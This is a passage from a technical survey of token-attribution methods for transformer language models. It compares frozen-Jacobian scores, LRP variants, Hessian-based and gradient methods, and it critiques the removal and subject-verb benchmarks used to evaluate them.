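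In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the ordinary gradient with one from a modified backward pass. They froze the normalisation denominators and the gate inside GELU or Swish, and in models with gated feed-forward blocks they also halved the gradient at the product. They compared the estimates from both gradients with real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, in which the two names swap roles. The table gives the correlations to two decimal places, first for the ordinary gradient and then for the modified one.

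| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
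| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

The modified gradient did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where both estimates were very accurate.

Normalisation offers one explanation. Suppose a patch replaces the vector (3, 4) with (5, 0). RMSNorm's output changes by (0.57, −1.13). The two vectors have the same length and therefore the same denominator, so the frozen matrix predicts this change exactly, even though the step is large. The ordinary Jacobian predicts (0.91, −0.68) because the vector gets shorter at the start of the step, and the linear estimate extends the effect of that shrinking to the whole step. Patching between two similar prompts often exchanges vectors of similar length, so the denominator changes little. Removing a vector altogether can change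 the length a lot, and then the frozen matrix loses this advantage.

Something similar happens in the activation functions. In the earlier Swish example, if x falls from 2 to 0, the frozen slope predicts the output's drop of 1.76 exactly, while the ordinary tangent predicts 2.18. If x falls only to 1, the true drop is 1.03, and the tangent's prediction of 1.09 is closer than the frozen slope's 0.88. The frozen slope therefore better predicts the effect of removing an input entirely, and the tangent better predicts the effect of a modest change.

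These correlations don't carry over directly to the frozen Jacobian's token scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe a rule for freezing attention weights but didn't use it in these experiments, so the results only support freezing normalisation and activation gates. They also patched internal vectors instead of input tokens, and all the prompts came from one task. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates exactly double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

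Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Besides the weak correlation mentioned earlier between relevance patching and averaged ordinary gradients, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that when each method picked the most important components for the same task, only 23% of the components picked by either method were picked by both. Both methods estimate the effect of patching, so they can't both be predicting it accurately when they disagree this much.

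### What second derivatives add

A gradient can be zero even though a large change would matter. One response is to include the curvature of the function:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. In the frozen model, a logit is linear in the embeddings, so its Hessian is zero. The curvature of the real model therefore comes entirely from the quantities that freezing holds constant.

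Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use curvature in a score for the token being predicted:

score_i = M_i (½ S_i + ½ I_i).

M_i measures how much attention flows from token i to the output position, weighted by the size of the value vectors. S_i estimates the curvature with respect to the embedding of token i, using products of the Hessian with random vectors. I_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token i masked. I_i can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a token makes the prediction more or less likely.

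HETA did much better than the other methods in the researchers' tests. One test measured how the model's predictions shifted when the researchers perturbed the input in line with the attributions. On a dataset where distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J 6B, and the next best method scored 2.05. The researchers also built 2,000 passages that join part of a story to a science text containing the answer to a question. They subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the science text, with the total normalised to 1. HETA scored 4.80 with GPT-J, and the next best method scored 3.60. By that definition, a method with no negative attributions couldn't score above 1, so the scale of the reported numbers is unclear.

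The results provide little evidence about curvature alone. I_i already measures the effect of removing the token, so HETA has a built-in advantage in tests that perturb tokens. But removing any one component lowered the results, which suggests that curvature contributes something. The main experiments didn't compare HETA with LRP or a frozen Jacobian.

S_i also does not capture redundancy between tokens, because it uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token's embedding to itself. Interactions between two tokens appear in the parts that relate one embedding to another. For example, the second derivatives of the product ab with respect to a alone and b alone are both zero, so the interaction appears only in the mixed derivative, which S_i leaves out.

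Even the full Hessian describes the function only near one point. Pramanik and colleagues motivate their method with the function log(1 + eᵗ), whose gradient is almost zero when t is very negative. But its second derivative is almost zero there too. If t rises from −10 to 2, the function rises by 2.13, but the second-order expansion around −10 predicts a rise of only 0.004.

### An impossibility theorem

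*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers tasks such as describing a model's behaviour around one input and identifying features the model wrongly relies on.

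A method is usually called complete if its scores add up to the output minus the output at a baseline. Frozen scores are complete in a Llama-style model when the baseline sets every embedding to zero. Every later vector is then zero too, so the baseline logit is 0 and the difference is the logit itself, which is what the scores add up to. A method is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Frozen scores are also linear when the two networks run side by side and we add their outputs.

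Integrated Gradients and SHAP depend only on the function a model computes, but frozen scores also depend on how the model computes it and on which factors we freeze, as the product ab showed. A theorem about methods that assign scores to functions would therefore apply to frozen scores only if we first fixed a rule for writing each function as a network and choosing which factors to freeze.

A small example shows the weakness is there regardless. Let f(t) = t and h(t) = t(3 − 2t), and freeze the bracket in h, as we would freeze a gate. At t = 1, both functions output 1, and t has a frozen score of 1 in both. Raising t to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 but lowers h to 0.88. Halving t halves f but leaves h at 1. We therefore can't predict from the score alone which way the output will move.

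The theorem allows scores to predict well for particular models and tasks, so it is consistent with the high correlations for relevance patching. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly, which can beat many complex attribution methods. To test whether the model's output on the Marin prompt depends on the county, we can replace the county with each of 20 other place names and record the logit of "most" each time. This takes little compute for one word but quickly takes much more for combinations, since a prompt of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs that might be redundant.

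Scores can still help by suggesting which tokens to test. Nanda recommends using attribution patching this way and checking the top candidates with real patching. In such a search, Nanda considers missing an important component worse than flagging an unimportant one. Frozen scores can miss important tokens because a token that acts only through queries and keys can score zero, like the query token in the hand-computed attention head, and so would not be selected for testing.

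### Influence through generated text

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so that reasoning is part of the input when the model produces the answer. The frozen Jacobian at the answer position scores those tokens in the same way as any others. It can attribute the answer to a token in the reasoning, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that token.

Automatic differentiation can't follow the connection, because the model draws each new token at random from its predicted probabilities and then looks up its embedding. A small change in the question shifts the probabilities but usually leaves the sampled token the same. When the token does change, its embedding jumps to a different vector.

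Suppose a clue in the question makes the model start with a sound first step 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the clue. The model answers correctly 95% of the time after a sound step and 20% of the time otherwise. The clue then raises the overall chance of a correct answer from 65% to 87.5%. But if the answer depends only on the written first step, the clue has no direct effect on the answer, and its frozen score for the answer can be zero.

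Ablation has the same ambiguity. If we remove the clue but keep the reasoning as written, we measure only the clue's direct effect. To include the indirect effect, we have to let the model write new reasoning. Because sampling is random, we have to do this many times and average the results.

One can also trace influence back in steps, first scoring the inputs to the answer and then the inputs to the earlier text that scored highly. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) does this for multi-turn conversations, with a procedure that works with any attribution method. Its benchmark has 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, with chains of up to 17 dependencies. On four open models, a single round of attribution found 11% to 38% of the true sources, while tracing back through the turns found 82% to 94%.

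*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up influence along all paths between tokens in models that handle both images and text. For a simplified example that doesn't discount longer paths, suppose a clue has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and 0.8 on a reasoning token, and that token has an influence of 0.5 on the answer. The path through the reasoning token contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the clue's total influence on the answer is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

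We could use frozen scores for the individual links, but multiplying them wouldn't give the effect of changing the clue. A frozen score at a reasoning token is a share of that token's logit, but the effect of changing the clue depends on how likely the model would be to write something else and what answer would follow.

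## How well do the scores do in tests?

Nobody knows how much "Marin" truly contributes to the prediction of "most", so researchers can't check attribution scores against correct values and have to test them indirectly. In one kind of test, they remove tokens in order of score and measure how the output changes. In the other, they choose texts where grammar or a label shows which words ought to matter, and check whether those words score highest.

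### Removing tokens in order of score

A removal test ranks the tokens of a prompt by score, replaces the top few with something uninformative and runs the model again. If the scores are good, the original prediction should become much less likely. Liu and colleagues replace the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors, and combine the three results into the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

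AOPC = Σ_i ½ (k_{i+1} − k_i)(Δ_i + Δ_{i+1}).

Here k_i is the fraction of tokens replaced, and Δ_i is the change in the log-probability of the correct word. If the three changes are −4, −6 and −10, the AOPC is ½ × 0.05 × (−10) + ½ × 0.1 × (−16) = −1.05. A more negative value is better. The 10% result has half of the total weight and the 5% result has a sixth. In a passage of 60 tokens, 5% is three tokens, so the AOPC barely measures whether a method put the right token first.

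The main weakness of such tests is that they feed the model inputs unlike any real text, so a large drop in probability may show only that the model handles unfamiliar input badly. Madsen and colleagues address this in their definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effect of a given kind of change to the input within a set tolerance, and that the change be valid. Replacing words with a mask token, for instance, is valid only if the model saw masked text in training. They argue that gradient scores fail the first requirement, because a gradient describes much smaller changes than people make, and that removal tests usually fail the second.

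Researchers also have not agreed on a replacement. They have used zero vectors, spaces, padding tokens and a special token for unknown words, and the choice can change how methods rank.

"Soft" removal tests, in which each token's score sets the probability of keeping it, also have a flaw. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, and may do better for that reason alone. If two methods rank the tokens identically but their scores average 0.8 and 0.2, the first keeps about four times as many tokens. To correct for this, the paper compares methods at the same average probability of keeping a token. Removing a fixed percentage of tokens, as in the AOPC, also avoids the problem.

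### Checking scores against words that should matter

The other kind of test checks, without changing the input, whether the scores pick out the word known to determine the prediction. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, so a good method should give "keys" a high score for predicting "are" over "is". A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the right word's rank across sentences. If the right word ranks first in one sentence and fourth in another, the result is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625.

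This test works only if the model relies on the word that grammatically determines the verb. In "These keys to the cabinet", that word is "keys", but "these" is also plural, and a model could use it to get the verb right. A faithful method would then give "these" a high score and be penalized for it.

Labelled answers cause a similar problem when the model makes a mistake, because the explanation should point to the words behind the answer the model gave. The model's own answer is therefore the fairer standard. Lee and Millan Arias tested their LRP method on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. For RoBERTa-large, the highest-scoring token was inside the labelled answer in 93.7% of cases and inside the model's own answer in 97.5%. For Flan-T5-large, the figures were 95.1% and 98.6%.

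The labels can also be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues, who introduced ALTI-Logit, tested it on subject–verb agreement and labelled the first subject in each sentence as the right word, even when the verb belonged to a later subject. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues corrected the labels and found 0.81. This increase is larger than many of the differences between methods in the same benchmark.

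### Most of the early gain came from normalisation

Ali and colleagues ran one of the first tests of freezing in transformers, and it is still useful because they froze attention and normalisation separately. They used nine datasets, seven of them text. The text classifiers started from BERT's embeddings. On SST-2, which consists of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the classifier was right 81.3% of the time.

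The first test started with a sentence made up entirely of unknown-word tokens and restored the real words in order of score, highest first. It measured the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, so higher is better. The second test removed words in order of absolute score, lowest first, and measured the squared change in the logits. A lower result is better in this test because removing unimportant words should change little.

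| Test | Gradient × input | Frozen attention | Frozen normalisation | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, restoring words | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB film reviews, restoring words | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Emotion in tweets, restoring words | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| SST-2, removing words | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| IMDB film reviews, removing words | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

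Freezing both attention and normalisation raised the SST-2 result by 0.061, and freezing normalisation alone raised it by 0.060. In the restoring test, freezing normalisation alone did better than freezing attention alone on all nine datasets. On IMDB, freezing attention alone did slightly worse than freezing nothing. This fits the theory that normalisation breaks conservation much more severely than attention does.

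Freezing attention helps more in the removing test on SST-2. With normalisation already frozen, freezing attention as well lowered the error from 1.78 to 1.56, about 40% of the total improvement from freezing both. Without frozen normalisation, it lowered the error only from 2.10 to 2.02. The benefit of freezing attention therefore seems to depend on first freezing normalisation, which has the larger effect.

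These results don't cover the complete frozen Jacobian, because Ali and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient in the feed-forward blocks. A small sentiment classifier also differs greatly from a model that predicts the next token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000.

### Subject and verb in six models

The most detailed test of frozen scores in language models is the benchmark by Arras and colleagues. It contains almost 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with at least one "attractor" between subject and verb, which is a noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet" after "keys". GPT-2 and Llama receive only the words before the verb, with a median length of eight or nine tokens, while BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked. The target is the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. The researchers scored only the sentences where the model predicted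 the right form, which made up 92% to 97% of the total.

The table compares AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit, LRP with frozen attention, and two scores from the ordinary gradient by the mean reciprocal rank of the subject. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient, a sensitivity score. The last column shows the result that random scores would give.

| Model | LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
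|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

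Frozen attention does better than AttnLRP in both GPT-2 models but worse in the other four, and much worse in Llama 3.2 1B. Both methods do much better than gradient × input in all six models. In GPT-2 small, gradient × input is no better than chance.

How much this reveals about the frozen Jacobian depends on the architecture. The LRP version also freezes normalisation and, in effect, the gates of activation functions. In GPT-2 and BERT, whose feed-forward blocks use GELU, its scores therefore equal the frozen Jacobian's contribution scores, apart from bias terms.

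Llama's SwiGLU blocks also multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx, and Arras and colleagues don't state how their LRP version divides the score of that product. The scores are the same as Golden's if it gives everything to Zx, but not if it splits the score equally between the two factors. The Llama results are therefore for either the frozen Jacobian or a similar method that treats attention and normalisation the same way.

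One of the benchmark's three other measures is how often the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens. For LRP, this was 73.8% in GPT-2 small and 69.0% in Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller gap than in the mean reciprocal rank. The gap is smaller because LRP often ranked the subject second in Llama. Together, the two measures imply that LRP ranked the subject first in at most 38% of sentences for Llama and second in at least 31%. For GPT-2 small, it ranked the subject first in at least half. AttnLRP ranked the subject first in at least two-thirds of sentences for Llama.

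Some other token must often rank first in Llama, and the beginning-of-text marker is an obvious candidate. ALTI-Logit, which also freezes attention, gives the marker high scores. GPT-2's inputs are typically one token shorter than Llama's, presumably because they have no marker. A high score for the first token may even help in GPT-2, since the subject comes before the attractor and is sometimes the first word. Arras and colleagues write that they don't yet understand why the results differ between model families. Leaving the first token out of the ranking would be a simple test of this explanation.

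The third measure is the share of all positive score that falls on the subject. By this measure, LRP narrowly beats ALTI-Logit in both GPT-2 models (0.367 to 0.342 in GPT-2 small), although ALTI-Logit is well ahead in the table. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace feed-forward blocks back to their inputs, so its lead in rank may mean that tracing them adds noise in GPT-2. But the two methods also combine layers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracing feed-forward blocks.

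The fourth measure is how well the signs of the scores match an expected pattern, in which the subject has a positive score and every other token has a zero or negative one. LRP scored 0.445 in GPT-2 small and 0.244 in Llama 3.2 1B, while random signs would give about 0.5. Arras and colleagues note that the best method came close to random and the others did worse, and they conclude that the expected pattern is wrong.

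### Zeroing tokens in longer texts

Liu and colleagues tested six models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, and Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains German talks with English translations, and the models had to predict the last word of the translation.

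Their scores are sensitivities from the ordinary Jacobian, so the test doesn't directly evaluate contribution scores from the frozen Jacobian. For each model and dataset, they compared the best of their three Scopes with the better of two baselines, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient. The Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. The other two were both on translation, where the comparison was inconclusive for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Integrated Gradients did better for Gemma 3 4B.

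The winning margins are mostly small. On LAMBADA with Llama 3.2 1B, Fisher Scope had an AOPC of −1.32, against −1.28 for Input × Gradient and −0.26 for random removal. The significance tests also somewhat favor the Scopes, because the researchers picked the best method on each side using the same passages they then used to compare them, and they had three Scopes to pick from but only two baselines.

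In the Gemma exception, the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. Temperature Scope came last among the five methods with zero vectors, but first when Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead.

| AOPC, Gemma 3 4B on translation | Zero vectors | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Input × Gradient | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 |
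| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 |

They suggest that Gemma's attention might explain the exception, since five of every six layers attend only to nearby tokens. But the attention was the same in both columns, so the choice of replacement must also matter. For the smaller Gemma on LAMBADA, the five methods' values ranged from −0.69 to −1.67 with zero vectors but were within 0.01 of each other with padding tokens. The order of the methods was much more stable in Llama and Qwen.

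A score can do well without using the word it is supposed to explain. With zero vectors, Fisher Scope did better than Semantic Scope in all 12 settings, even though only Semantic Scope uses the correct word. This is the most surprising finding because the test measures the drop in that word's probability, which should favor Semantic Scope.

Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also those that likely predictions depend on most. The test may instead mainly measure general damage. If zeroing a token disrupts the model's processing, almost any confident prediction becomes less likely, so a method that finds such tokens will score well without explaining why the model favored one word over another. Measuring the change in the difference between two logits would help distinguish these explanations. This matters for frozen contributions because their main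 attraction is that they divide up the score of one particular word, and doing so hardly improves a method's result on this test.

A good result in one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result in another, even for nearly identical scores in the same model. For Llama 3.2 1B, the size of the ordinary gradient has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.366 on subject–verb agreement, barely above the 0.326 of random scores. In the test by Liu and colleagues on the same model, Semantic Scope, which is the length of the ordinary gradient, has an AOPC of −1.30, close to the best result. The two tests use different texts and targets, so these results don't contradict each other.

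### Newer tests of close relatives

Some newer methods are close enough to the frozen Jacobian for their results to be informative. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream into one part per token and carries the parts through the layers, keeping attention weights, denominators and neuron activations fixed. The parts add up to the real output. DePass differs from the frozen Jacobian in the feed-forward blocks, where it divides each neuron's output among the tokens using a softmax over what they add to the neuron's input. With two tokens, if one adds 2 and the other adds nothing, they receive 88% and 12% of the output.

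In Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by gradient or attention methods. This held for both factual sentences and "Mary and John" prompts. In tests that kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with attention scores slightly ahead.

Hong and colleagues also tested DePass on a more practical task. They gave models questions along with false information, trained a classifier to detect untruthfulness in the hidden states, and used DePass to trace the classifier's output back to tokens. Masking the tokens DePass identified raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on one dataset from 10% to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that masks tokens according to their own hidden states. The model scored 58% when given no false information. DePass did better than the earlier method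 in 10 of 12 comparisons, and did worse with both Qwen 2 models on the other dataset.

DePass did less well when other researchers tested it. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, LTP, on Llama 3.1 8B. They zeroed the embeddings of the top tokens in one run and of all the other tokens in another. The table gives the area under the probability curve for the second kind of run minus that for the first, so higher is better.

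| Method | Factual sentences | SQuAD v2 | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input × Gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass does worse than plain attention weights on all three datasets, including the factual sentences where Hong and colleagues had found it better at picking out critical tokens. On film reviews, it does worse than chance. The two groups used different models and replaced tokens differently, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the disagreement.

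LTP bears more directly on the frozen Jacobian. It runs a target direction backward through the model, giving a share p of the credit to content (the values in attention and Zx in SwiGLU) and the remaining 1 − p to routing (the queries, keys and gates). At p = 1, the formulas reduce to the frozen Jacobian's contribution scores. Jantsch and colleagues varied p on the factual sentences and found that token scores did best with p between 0.5 and 0.7, rather than at 1. For scoring attention heads and neurons, the best value was about 0.2.

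This is probably the clearest evidence so far on whether to freeze routing, because only the division of credit changes along the scale. Jantsch and colleagues report that further tests on very different tasks also support an even split (p = 0.5) as a default. The result agrees with the tests of GIM, where methods that let some credit pass through queries and keys did better than freezing attention. However, the tests on factual sentences are limited because they used only zero vectors as the replacement.

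On harder material, the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP may be small. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which language models failed on realistic benchmarks. It compared AttnLRP, the ordinary gradient and CP-LRP, whose scores in a Llama model match the frozen Jacobian's. One case concerned why a model had written a comma rather than "and". Both LRP methods, unlike the gradient, gave high scores to words such as "not allowed" and "commas" in the instructions, and AttnLRP's scores were more sharply focused on those words. Across all the cases, the paper concludes that the two LRP methods are comparable and that either can be used.

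Given these mixed results, one option is to choose the rules by experiment. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies LRP to transformers trained on cell data, uses a removal test to select the best combination of rules for each architecture. This is sensible if a separate test measures how good the chosen combination is. Otherwise, the rules may suit only the particular replacement used in the removal test.

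### What a direct test would need

Golden compares the reconstructed output with the real one but reports no benchmark of token scores. The closest evidence comes from LRP in GPT-2, where the scores match those from the frozen Jacobian apart from biases, and from methods such as CP-LRP in newer models. A direct test would compare contributions from the frozen Jacobian with those from AttnLRP and gradient × input on the same prompts.

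The test should also freeze attention, normalisation and gates separately and in combination, as Ali and colleagues did for the first two. That makes eight versions, including one with nothing frozen. Without this comparison, a good result would not be evidence for freezing attention, because it could come entirely from freezing normalisation, as it nearly did on SST-2.

The target should be a difference between two logits, so that tokens don't get credit merely for disrupting the model. The test needs at least two kinds of replacement, and real words would be better than zeros or padding. For the Marin prompt, these could be other place names. The beginning-of-text marker should stay in place when other tokens are removed, and its score should appear separately, since it might otherwise decide the ranking, as it may have done in Llama.

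Ranks alone don't show whether the scores have the right size and sign. Comparing the frozen prediction for a specific replacement, g_i·(x′_i − x_i), with the measured change in the target would show both, and would also meet the first of the two requirements that Madsen and colleagues set.

The prompts should include words that act mainly through routing, like the second "John" in the "Mary and John" sentences. A method could do very well on question-answering datasets and still miss such words, because those datasets mostly test whether it finds the words that a model copies.

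Such a test would take a modest amount of computing for a model with 1 or 3 billion parameters. The Llama version of the subject–verb benchmark has 28,629 sentences with an average of 11 tokens, so replacing every token once would take about 315,000 short forward passes.
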